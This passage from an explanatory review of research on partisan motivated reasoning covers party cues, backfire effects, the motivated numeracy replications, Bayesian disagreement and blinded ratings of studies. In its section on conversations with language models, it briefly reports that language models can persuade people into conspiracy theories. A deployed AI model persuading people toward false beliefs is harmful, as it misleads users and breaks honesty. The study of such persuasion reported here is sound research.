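| Liberals | Harsh | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) |
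| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favour) |
| Conservatives | Harsh | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favour) |

With no party named, liberals preferred the generous scheme and conservatives the harsh one, as one would expect. The party labels reversed both preferences.

Students do not seem to have stopped reading once they saw the label. Conservatives in the third experiment said they had read just as closely when parties were named, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 with labels and 10.1 without). Cohen proposes that the label changes what people take the policy to be. A Republican who hears that Republicans support a job training scheme may think of it as teaching useful skills, and otherwise as giving money away. The third experiment did not support this, since the labels had no effect on how favourable the students' written thoughts were. Cohen reports that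 in the fourth, the labels did change the facts people assumed about the policy and the moral values they connected with it.

The students were largely unaware of this. When they rated the influences on their opinion in the first experiment, they gave the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican 3.25. But they thought party positions would sway other people, especially their political opponents.

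These numbers are hard to generalise from because the samples were small and the students were strong partisans. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the scheme, so students were responding to more than a party label. Cohen ran a version with only the percentages, using 29 liberals. Hearing that Democrats opposed the generous scheme lowered their support from 5.20 to 4.07, which is a clear effect but only brought them to about the middle of the scale. The content of the scheme also mattered more than the main result suggests. In the first experiment, both liberal and conservative students preferred a generous scheme to a harsh one if Republicans backed it, perhaps because they trusted politicians who seemed to be going against their own bias.

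Larger studies support the general finding. In 2009, Adam Berinsky reported an experiment in which 4,019 American adults considered military intervention in South Korea. Changing both parties' positions from opposition to support raised support for intervention by 12 to 22 per cent, while changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties changed support by 5 to 12 per cent. Voters also follow their parties outside experiments. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own party had begun.

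Party labels seem to have less influence when people have clear information about a policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports this finding from Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, who also found that encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

### Whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, pooled the results of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. It included only experiments that gave people essentially the same information and varied whether it helped or hurt their political side. A typical experiment might use two descriptions of the same study, one with a result that liberals like and the other with a result that conservatives like. The difference in how people rate the two descriptions is the measure of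 bias.

People judged information more favourably when it was congenial to their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245. This is a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, and much smaller than Cohen's experiments would suggest. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the two sides. They also thought that much of the supposed bias was not irrational, because people with different beliefs should judge evidence differently, and nobody can call a judgement biased without a standard of accuracy. They preferred research on general habits of thought, which in their view shows liberals doing somewhat better in current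 American politics.

Ditto's team answered that the experiments covered the central issues of American politics and gave both sides similar motives and opportunities to be biased. They had also tried to choose experiments in which differing beliefs were a poor explanation for the results.

That answer is reasonable, but it limits what the comparison can establish. If an experimenter tempts liberals and conservatives equally and both give in equally, they probably have much the same psychological weakness. But they may not hold equally inaccurate beliefs, because that also depends on how often each side's politicians and news sources tempt them in ordinary life, which an experiment with equal temptations can't measure.

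### Whether loyalty shuts out information

A person can follow their party and still take in an argument, so the welfare experiments don't show that arguments are useless once a party has taken a position. Suppose a leaflet raises Tom's support for the speed limit by 5 points, and an attack on the limit by a politician he admires lowers it by 10. If he hears both and the effects add up, he ends 5 points lower. If loyalty makes him ignore the leaflet, he ends 10 points lower. He moves towards the politician in both cases, so an experiment has to test the leaflet with and without the politician's attack to tell which has happened.

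In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave 4,531 Americans persuasive messages about 24 policies, and told some of them that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but the messages worked about as well whether or not a leader contradicted them. People seemed to treat the argument and the leader's view as separate pieces of information.

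In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock drew on a large set of survey experiments and found that information usually moves people's views a little in the direction it supports. People who start on opposite sides move by similar amounts, and some of the change lasts. If Maria gives the speed limit an 80 per cent chance of working and Tom gives it 30 per cent, a good new report in its favour might move them to 84 and 34 per cent. The gap between them would still be 50 points, so someone who looked only at the gap could easily conclude that they had ignored the report.

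Most of Coppock's evidence concerns information and arguments rather than orders from a party. The effects are small, but the evidence counts strongly against polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that people moved away from unwelcome evidence in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

### The backfire effect

Moving away from a correction is called the "backfire effect". Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave the best-known example in 2010. They showed students a news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added a correction saying that inspectors had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. Evidence for the effect was mixed at the time, and *The Failure of Fact Checking* (2014) cites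 studies on both sides.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments, with more than 10,100 people, that tested corrections on 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divided the parties. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

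Nyhan and Reifler accepted much of this and joined Porter and Wood on a study of Donald Trump's supporters, published in 2020. Fact-checks of Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not change how they felt about him. Nyhan argued in 2021 that political misperceptions last so long because the benefit of a correction fades quickly and people often hear the false claim again from politicians they trust, not because of the backfire effect. Loyalty may therefore affect which claims people keep hearing more than whether they believe a correction.

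### Conversations with a language model

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested corrections that were longer than the usual sentence or two and tailored to each person. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that convinced them. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was important to who they were.

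That result counts against the view that identity makes beliefs immune to evidence. Many of these people may never have met anyone who knew enough about their theory to answer them in detail. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

In 2024, few people thought of chatbots as belonging to a political party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people do. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which tried to change their mind.

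Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and a quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The last quarter read this too, as well as some true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They also saw a photograph of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician they were likely to dislike.

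With no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, which is 28 per cent less. The share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34 per cent with no warning and 22 per cent with the strongest. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so the effect depended on which side the model seemed to favour. Strong partisans were not affected significantly more than weak ones, nor Republicans significantly more than Democrats.

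People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more during the conversation. This resembles what Taber and Lodge's students did with arguments they disliked, and DiGiuseppe and Robison take it as a sign of motivated reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but a person who has just read that a source is slanted against them has a good reason to question it even if they only want the truth. Even with Altman's photograph in front of them, people moved more than two-thirds as far as those who had no warning.

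### News about what the other party does

A label can also be attached to behaviour. Churchill, Gao and Rong (2026), in *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, found some evidence that people become more willing to get vaccinated when they hear that more of their opponents do so than they thought. If people mainly wanted to be unlike their opponents, hearing this should put them off.

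Researchers first surveyed 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and found that 46 per cent of the Democrats and 28 per cent of the Republicans had received a Covid-19 vaccine in the previous year. In August 2024, they asked another 288 Democrats and 291 Republicans to estimate figures like these for one of the parties, and offered a cash bonus that rewarded honest estimates. Each participant then learned one true figure and said whether they planned to get vaccinated.

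Learning the other party's vaccination rate affected whether people said they would get vaccinated, but learning their own party's rate had no detectable effect. People who had underestimated the other party's rate by about 26 points became roughly 12 percentage points more likely to say they would get vaccinated, compared with an average of 38 per cent. The same estimate implies that people who had guessed too high became less likely to say so. Most participants overestimated vaccination rates, so publicising the true figures might have discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

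Churchill and colleagues call most of their results inconclusive. The effect was clear only among Democrats who learned about Republicans. They tested five kinds of figure for each party, and one of ten comparisons may look significant by chance, although their placebo tests found no similar pattern. The reason for the effect may be that people expect Republicans to be reluctant to get vaccinated, so a Republican who does is more persuasive than a Democrat. Cohen's students may have reasoned similarly when they warmed to a generous welfare scheme that Republicans backed.

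## Whether skill at reasoning makes partisans more biased

Taber and Lodge found the most bias among the students who knew most about politics. But political knowledge is different from skill at reasoning, and the well-informed students may have had firmer opinions to defend. Kahan and colleagues looked instead at numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers, in the gun-control experiment they reported alongside their theory of identity-protective cognition.

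Researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of why people disagree about facts, such as whether a gun ban reduces crime. One is that many people can't interpret evidence and rely on quick impressions. If so, people who are good with numbers should read the same figures in much the same way, whatever their politics. The other is that people are protecting their standing in a group. People who are good with numbers have as much standing to protect as anyone else and are better equipped to protect it, so the liberals and conservatives among them should disagree more than those who are worse with numbers.

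Surveys had already found that the Americans who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. A survey can't easily show why, since people who follow science closely may also read more of what their own side writes about it. An experiment can help by showing everyone the same figures.

### A table that misleads at first glance

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 US adults for the experiment in spring 2013, and Kahan and colleagues published the final version in 2017. Participants took a nine-question numeracy test and scored 3.7 on average. Such tests include questions like how many people out of 1,000 will get a disease if the chance is 10 per cent, as well as questions with a tempting wrong answer.

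Some participants then read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They saw the four counts in the table below, without the totals or percentages.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't. The answer depends on the share of each group that got better. It is an easy mistake to conclude that the cream works because 223 is far more than 75, since most of the people who went without it also got better. Comparing 223 with 107 is another easy mistake. More than twice as many people used the cream as didn't, so more of them would have recovered even if it did nothing.

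The right comparison is between proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 (83.6 per cent) of the 128 who didn't use it. People who used the cream were therefore more likely to get worse.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the right answer was that the cream helped. The rest read about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had gone down or up. This problem also had two versions, with opposite right answers. Kahan and colleagues assigned people to the four versions at random.

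Across all four versions, 59 per cent of people chose the wrong answer. That is more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because Kahan and colleagues picked numbers for which both tempting comparisons give the wrong result.

### The same numbers about guns

Numeracy helped people a lot with the skin-cream problem, but only near the top of the scale. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, 48 per cent got it right. Among roughly the top tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine test questions correctly, 75 per cent did. When the table was about guns, only 57 per cent of this top group were right.

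The drop from 75 to 57 per cent suggests that something about the gun question interfered with good reasoning, but it doesn't show that partisanship was the cause. To test that, Kahan and colleagues compared liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans. They fitted a statistical model to everyone's answers and used it to estimate how much more likely people with seven correct test answers would be to read the gun figures correctly than people with three. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

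| | Right answer suited their side | Right answer suited the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

The gains were clearly different from zero only when the right answer suited people's politics, so the gap between partisans widened. Among people who got three test questions right, those whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those on the other side. Among people who got seven right, the difference was 45 points. Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream figures.

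Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Suppose Tom, who is good with numbers, finds the same figures in a report on speed limits, with "collisions fell" at the top of the left-hand column. The limit seems at first to work, because collisions fell in 223 of the towns that have it. Tom doesn't like this result, so he works out the percentages and correctly finds that collisions were more likely to fall in towns without the limit. If the headings are swapped, the limit seems at first to have failed. Tom likes that result, so he doesn't check it and gets the answer wrong. A friend who is bad with numbers would be just as unhappy to see that the limit seemed to work, but he wouldn't be able to find the mistake.

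They concluded that better science education, however valuable, would not end disputes like the one over guns. They thought the remedy was to keep questions of fact from becoming signs of group membership. They accepted that a habit of mind other than numeracy might protect people from this kind of bias, but thought that few people had it.

The sample is small for such a conclusion. If a tenth of the participants were in the top group, about 110 people were in it, and about 55 of them would have seen the gun figures. Dividing those 55 by politics and by which answer was right leaves about 14 in each group. Fitting smooth curves to everyone's answers partly makes up for this, but the estimates then depend on the shape of the curves. The 20-point increase in the partisan gap had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The model's term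 for the combined effect of numeracy, politics and which answer was right was only just statistically significant, with a z-score of 2.17 against a usual threshold of 1.96.

The study also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun figures correctly when they showed that a ban increased crime than when they showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. If so, both expectations and loyalties affected how people read the table, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the partisan gap.

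### Motivation to reason and motivated reasoning

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue that selective effort may not be motivated reasoning. They start from Kahan's definition, in which people engaged in politically motivated reasoning unconsciously weigh evidence by whether it suits their group. They then reconstruct the process that is supposed to make numerate people more polarized, and find that it involves "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning".

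When Tom dislikes his first impression, he does the arithmetic and reads the table correctly. When he likes it, he makes the mistake most people make about the skin cream, where they have no stake in the answer. What he wants to be true affects only whether he does the arithmetic, not how much weight he gives the figures. If this is right, the experiment would be poor support for identity-protective cognition as Kahan defines it, even if every other laboratory had repeated the result.

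The objection is a good one against Kahan's definition, but less so against the broader idea. On Kunda's account, a wish can influence which rules of reasoning a person applies, and Tom applies the right rule only when he needs it. The effect on his beliefs can be large. Suppose he reads 20 reports, all misleading at first glance. Ten really show the limit working, and ten show it failing. He checks the ten that seem to favour the limit and correctly finds that they don't. He doesn't check the ten that seem to go against it, so he never learns that they favour it. He ends up believing that all 20 reports count against the limit, although every calculation he did was correct.

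The difference matters more for choosing a remedy. Clearer presentation may not help people who discount unwelcome evidence, but people who stop reasoning too early only need a reason to check their answer, or a table they can read correctly at a glance.

### The dispute over failed replications

An early attempt to repeat the experiment had 55 participants, too few to settle much. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found signs of motivated reasoning in general, but not that more numerate people were more prone to it. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project asked whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan emailed Ballarini and Sloman to object that their sample was too small, and its spread of numeracy and politics too different from his, for a fair comparison. The email is quoted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), on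 the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

Kahan was right about this. To find out whether numerate partisans are more biased, researchers have to measure bias in both more and less numerate people and compare the two. Each measurement has its own error, and the comparison combines them. A study can therefore be large enough to show that partisans are biased but much too small to show whether numeracy makes any difference. Researchers also need plenty of highly numerate people on each political side, since in the original experiment numeracy made little difference until near the top of the scale.

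Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied to the doubters in a 2017 paper, calling rumours of the effect's non-replication "greatly exaggerated". They reported repeating the experiment successfully with 1,596 people. This is evidence in their favour, though Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, point out that a replication by another laboratory is more persuasive.

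Connor and colleagues tried one themselves, with 746 people, most of them British, and a table about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalization. The table used the original numbers, and 43 per cent of people got the answer right. People did better when the answer fitted their values, but there was no sign that this effect was stronger among the more numerate. The result is weaker than it looks, because Connor and colleagues ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people they had planned. They also had everyone research the topic online for ten minutes beforehand, in the hope of reducing bias, and had no comparison group that skipped this step.

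In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) avoided the small-sample problem by testing about 3,000 people, and they committed to their analysis in advance. They did not find that politics and numeracy generally interacted in the way Kahan had reported.

Researchers disagree about how many replications have succeeded. Connor and colleagues listed four successes, including Kahan and Peters's own, and set aside the study of 55 people. Three years later, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results, including Persson's. The successful study had asked Australians about climate change. Part of the disagreement may be about words. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated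 numeracy effect", although they found no extra polarization among numerate people. They seem to mean only that people read figures more accurately when the figures suit their politics, which others would call ordinary partisan bias.

### A representative sample and five issues

Kahan and Peters also argued that only a large sample of typical Americans could show the effect. Most of the failed replications had used volunteers from online marketplaces or people in other countries. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn at random from the US population, and checked with one of the original experimenters that it was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study.

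Each person saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to be right, whether or not the answer suited their politics. The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a right answer by 11.1 points when it did and by 11.0 points when it didn't.

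On gun control, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite of Kahan's. People in the less numerate half of the sample were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate half. This difference was not statistically significant, and only about 470 people saw the gun table, slightly fewer than in the original experiment. The study's evidence is stronger when its five issues are taken together. More numerate people seemed more biased only on taxation, and that difference could also easily have been chance.

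This is the best test so far, and its sample was the kind that Kahan and Peters had asked for. It is hard to see how the original claim can still be defended. Numeracy might have increased bias in 2013 but not in 2022, though nobody has given a good reason to expect that change.

### When party made no difference

Even the bias towards answers that suit one's own side doesn't appear on every divisive subject. In the last week of October 2020, just before the US presidential election, Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed Americans tables about lockdowns, face masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a Covid-19 treatment (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022). They expected Republicans and Democrats to read the tables differently. Among the 1,500 people in the final sample, the two parties did about equally well on every table,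 and more numerate people were no more partisan in their answers.

People's existing beliefs seemed to matter much more. One table, meant to be politically neutral, compared how often Covid-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. Overall, 86 per cent of people concluded that the cough was more common with Covid-19, so 84 per cent were right when the figures supported that conclusion and 91 per cent were wrong when they didn't. No party had a position on dry coughs, and Maguire and colleagues think most people were just answering from what they had heard, without working through the numbers, rather than protecting a belief or loyalty.

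That is plausible, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the partisan result. In most of these experiments numerate people read the tables much better than others, but on the four divisive Covid-19 tables they did no better. If hardly anyone was doing the arithmetic, the study couldn't show whether people do it selectively. Maguire and colleagues also had to guess which answer each party would like. They guessed that Democrats would welcome evidence of vaccine side effects, because at the time any vaccine would have come from the Trump administration, but some Democrats may have felt differently.

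Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, compared politics and prior belief more directly. They asked 1,000 US adults what effect they expected the skin cream or the gun ban to have, then gave them the corresponding problem. When Yu and Opfer sorted people by politics, they found no clear sign that numeracy increased bias, though a further analysis suggested that the data were too weak to rule it out. When they sorted people by expectation, they did find this effect, with more numerate people doing better when the figures confirmed their expectation and worse when the figures contradicted it.

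This happened with the skin cream as well as with guns, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. Numerate people may rely more on what they already think, or feel surer of it. In this sample, politics correlated only weakly (0.24) with what people thought about guns, which would make any effect of politics harder to detect. But Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis of expectations, and 57 per cent of the people asked about the cream expected it to make rashes worse, which is strange. Some of them may have answered carelessly.

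### Doing the arithmetic for people

If people are biased because they stop calculating too early, they should be less biased when there is nothing left to calculate. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 974 and 1,004 people in the UK. Their table on a divisive topic was about whether support for Islamic extremism was higher or lower in German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to tradition, authority and punishment, and compared high scorers with low scorers.

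In the second experiment, 64 per cent of high scorers read the table correctly when it showed that extremism had increased, but only 31 per cent when it showed that extremism had decreased. When they saw the same table again with percentages added to each cell, the figures were 64 and 62 per cent. Low scorers also improved, and the gap between their congenial and uncongenial answers shrank from 19 points to 13.

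No group saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. That seems unlikely to explain most of it, because a second look should also have helped high scorers with the congenial answer, and their accuracy there didn't change. In the first experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues had instead explained the whole calculation in a paragraph of text, which reduced the bias only slightly. They suspect that many people didn't read it properly.

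These results fit Kunda's prediction that bias increases when evidence is ambiguous, since a table of raw counts is easier to read two ways than one that shows "75%" above "84%". They also fit Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's account of selective effort, since people determined to discount unwelcome evidence could still have done so when the table showed percentages.

Gustafsson and colleagues reproduced one part of the original experiment. Numerate people were less accurate about prayer rooms than about skin cream, by 20 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the second, much like the drop from 75 to 57 per cent that Kahan had found. Less numerate people showed no such drop, perhaps because they were close to guessing on both topics. But the drop among numerate people did not depend on whether the correct answer suited their ideology. A divisive topic can apparently make skilled people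 reason worse without making them more one-sided, though the comparison covered only about a third of each sample and could have missed a modest effect.

### Why numerate partisans can still disagree

The claim that skill makes partisans more biased is now doubtful. It was first based on a small sample and a narrowly significant result, its main independent support is one Australian study, and it failed in the test that best met its defenders' conditions. Some evidence for it comes from outside the table experiments, including Kahan's 2013 report that people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers were also more selective about which evidence they accepted. Stagnaro and colleagues note that results like these could also arise if such people rely more on their existing beliefs, whatever their group thinks.

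The claim that people read figures more accurately when the figures suit their views has held up much better. Connor, Stagnaro, Gustafsson and their colleagues found this on subjects from taxes to prayer rooms. The Covid-19 study is the main exception. In the representative sample the advantage was modest, at about 9 points, and it fell only to about 8 when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the policy. Some of it may also come from insincere answers, which is one reason researchers sometimes pay participants for accuracy.

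Teaching people to reason with numbers is therefore worthwhile, but won't by itself bring partisans together. Suppose less numerate people correctly read 45 per cent of tables that support their own side and 36 per cent of tables that support their opponents. If better numeracy adds 11 points to each, the figures become 56 and 47 per cent. People on both sides now make fewer mistakes, but the gap between the two kinds of table is still 9 points.

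## Telling bias apart from differing prior beliefs and insincere answers

People interpret a table more accurately when the right answer suits their side, but loyalty may not be the reason. They may have already expected that answer, or, when the right answer was unwelcome, they may have worked it out and chosen not to give it. Both explanations are also possible for most of the experiments on arguments, policies and scientific studies.

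### How two fair-minded people can go on disagreeing

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A person who puts odds of 4:1 on a claim thinks it is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

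Suppose Maria puts the odds that the speed limit works at 4:1, and Tom puts them at 1:4. A new report shows fewer collisions, and both think such a report is twice as likely if the limit works as if it doesn't. Each therefore doubles their odds, which takes Maria to 8:1 and Tom to 1:2. Neither has made a mistake, even though Maria is now surer that the limit works and Tom still thinks it probably doesn't.

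Now suppose Tom gives the report less weight because it favours the limit. He multiplies his odds by 1.25, although he would have given full weight to an equally good report that opposed the limit.

| Reader | Odds before | Multiplied by | Odds after | Probability that the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4:1 | 2 | 8:1 | 80% → 89% |
| Tom, fair-minded | 1:4 | 2 | 1:2 | 20% → 33% |
| Tom, biased | 1:4 | 1.25 | 5:16 | 20% → 24% |

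A fair-minded Tom would need three independent reports like this one to conclude that the limit probably works. The biased Tom would need seven, even though each one shifts his belief in the right direction.

Someone who knows only that Tom and Maria still disagree can't tell whether Tom is biased. Kahan has made this point on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, where he calls studies invalid if they infer motivated reasoning just because people didn't change their minds or partisans didn't converge. The sign of bias is that the weight Tom gives a report depends on which side it supports.

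### Why a change of weight can also be innocent

In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed research on how people form opinions about climate change. They argued that most of the evidence for directional motives is equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but starting from different beliefs or trusting different sources. Psychologists call this the observational equivalence problem.

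Trust in the source can make a fair-minded person respond unequally to good and bad news. Suppose Tom thinks the council wants its policy to look good. He believes it would publish a favourable report 90 per cent of the time if the limit worked and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. A favourable report then multiplies his odds by only 1.5. The council would publish an unfavourable report 10 per cent of the time if the limit worked and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't, so an unfavourable report divides his odds by 4. Tom reacts far more strongly to the news he likes, purely because of what he believes about the council. (His low opinion of the council may itself come from years of motivated reasoning, but an experiment that lasts ten minutes can't show that.)

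Many of even the well-controlled experiments in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues can't rule out explanations other than bias. Jared Celniker, one of its co-authors, conceded this in his dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022). He explains that most of the 51 experiments changed either the party attached to a policy or the result of a study. People who joined a party because they think it is usually right, for example, can reasonably treat its support as evidence that a policy is good.

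Experiments that change a study's result are harder to interpret, because a surprising result is a good reason to doubt the study that produced it. If a kitchen scale gives a cat's weight as 40 kilograms, the sensible conclusion is that the scale is broken.

The same reasoning applies to the traffic report. Suppose that before reading the result, Tom and Maria agree that the study has a one in three chance of being good. A good study always gets the right answer, and a bad one is right half the time. The study then finds that the limit works. By Bayes' rule, Maria should raise her estimate that the study was good from 33 to 44 per cent, and Tom should lower his to 17 per cent. If an experimenter now asks them to rate its quality, Tom will rate it much lower than Maria, and he would have rated it higher if the study had found the opposite. These ratings follow from Bayes' rule, even though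 they look exactly like bias. The result is still twice as likely if the limit works, so both of them should double their odds that it works, as in the first example.

Tom makes a mistake only if he counts his doubt twice. If he marks the study down to 17 per cent because of its result, then uses this lower figure to decide how much the result should change his view, he will multiply his odds by 1.4 when he should have doubled them. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper made a similar distinction in their 1979 death penalty study. They thought that people could reasonably be more sceptical of a surprising finding, but that they should not then use the evidence they had marked down to strengthen the belief that had made them sceptical.

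### Thaler's true and fake news

One solution is to give people a message that gives them no reason to change their beliefs. Thaler (2020) did this in *The Fake News Effect* by tailoring each message to what the person already believed.

Participants first answered a factual question with their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants then received a message that the answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", whose messages were always true, or "Fake News", whose messages were always false. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

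Suppose someone guesses 60 and considers the true figure equally likely to be above or below that. From their perspective, True News and Fake News are then each equally likely to send a "higher" or a "lower" message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a "higher" message gives no evidence about which source sent it. This holds for both a Republican who guessed 80 and a Democrat who guessed 45, because each message refers to the person's own guess.

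Thaler's model adds a term for motive to Bayes' rule:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φm

Here m is how much more a person would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how much that preference affects their reasoning. For a perfectly fair reasoner, φ is zero. The design removes the middle term because the log of 1 is zero, so any effect of the message's direction should come from φm.

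Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed 987 people, who could raise their chance of a $10 bonus by answering accurately. On nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (about 62 per cent against 53 per cent on average). The odds they gave the congenial messages were about 1.45 times the odds they gave the uncongenial ones, when the two should have been equal. The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics and stronger among people with stronger party preferences. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler confirmed the results a year later with new participants.

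People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones. Someone who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama, for example, has probably already guessed too high. A true message then says that the answer is lower, while a false one says that it is even higher, which is what they want to hear.

The design depends on the first guess being a real median. Many people may not know what a median is, but Thaler found similar results among those whose guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave. The effect could still arise without any motive if people guess hastily at first, then move towards their party's view when the second screen prompts them to think again. People spent about as long on messages they liked (14.6 seconds) as on the others (14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule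 it out. Even so, Thaler's study is probably the cleanest evidence that political wishes affect how people judge information. It also suggests that the effect is moderate when the message itself contains no information.

### Rating a study before seeing its result

Thaler's design only works for questions with a numerical answer. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) examined how people judge scientific studies. Some participants rated a politically relevant study's methods before learning its result, and others rated them afterwards. The first group's blinded ratings show what people think of the methods when the result can't influence them.

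Across four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people, those who knew a study's result rated its methods differently from people with similar views who didn't. Knowing the result lowered ratings of studies with unwelcome results much more than it raised ratings of studies with welcome ones. Whether people rated the methods before or after learning the result also affected how credible they found unwelcome results and how they changed their beliefs in response.

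Blinding alone can't distinguish bias from differing prior beliefs, because Tom could reasonably lower his opinion of the traffic study once he knew what it had found. Even the uneven pattern in that example, where the result lowered Tom's estimate of the study by 17 points and raised Maria's by only 11, could arise without bias. Celniker replies that this defence works better for ratings of how believable a finding is than for ratings of the methods. An unexpected result may be a reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but it doesn't change the size of a 2,000-person sample. This is a good reply as long as participants rate the methods they read about and don't use the rating to express a general distrust of the study.

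The experiments also compared what people wanted to be true with what they expected. Each affected the ratings independently, though the two were closely linked. Part of what looks like loyalty in these experiments is therefore a bias towards what people already believe. Tom could show that bias about a skin cream as easily as about a speed limit.

### Changing the motive itself

If political motives cause polarization, strengthening them should increase it. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tested this in two experiments by telling people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way. Kahan's theory implies that the best reasoners should then become the most polarized. They didn't, and if anything the instruction was associated with less polarization among them.

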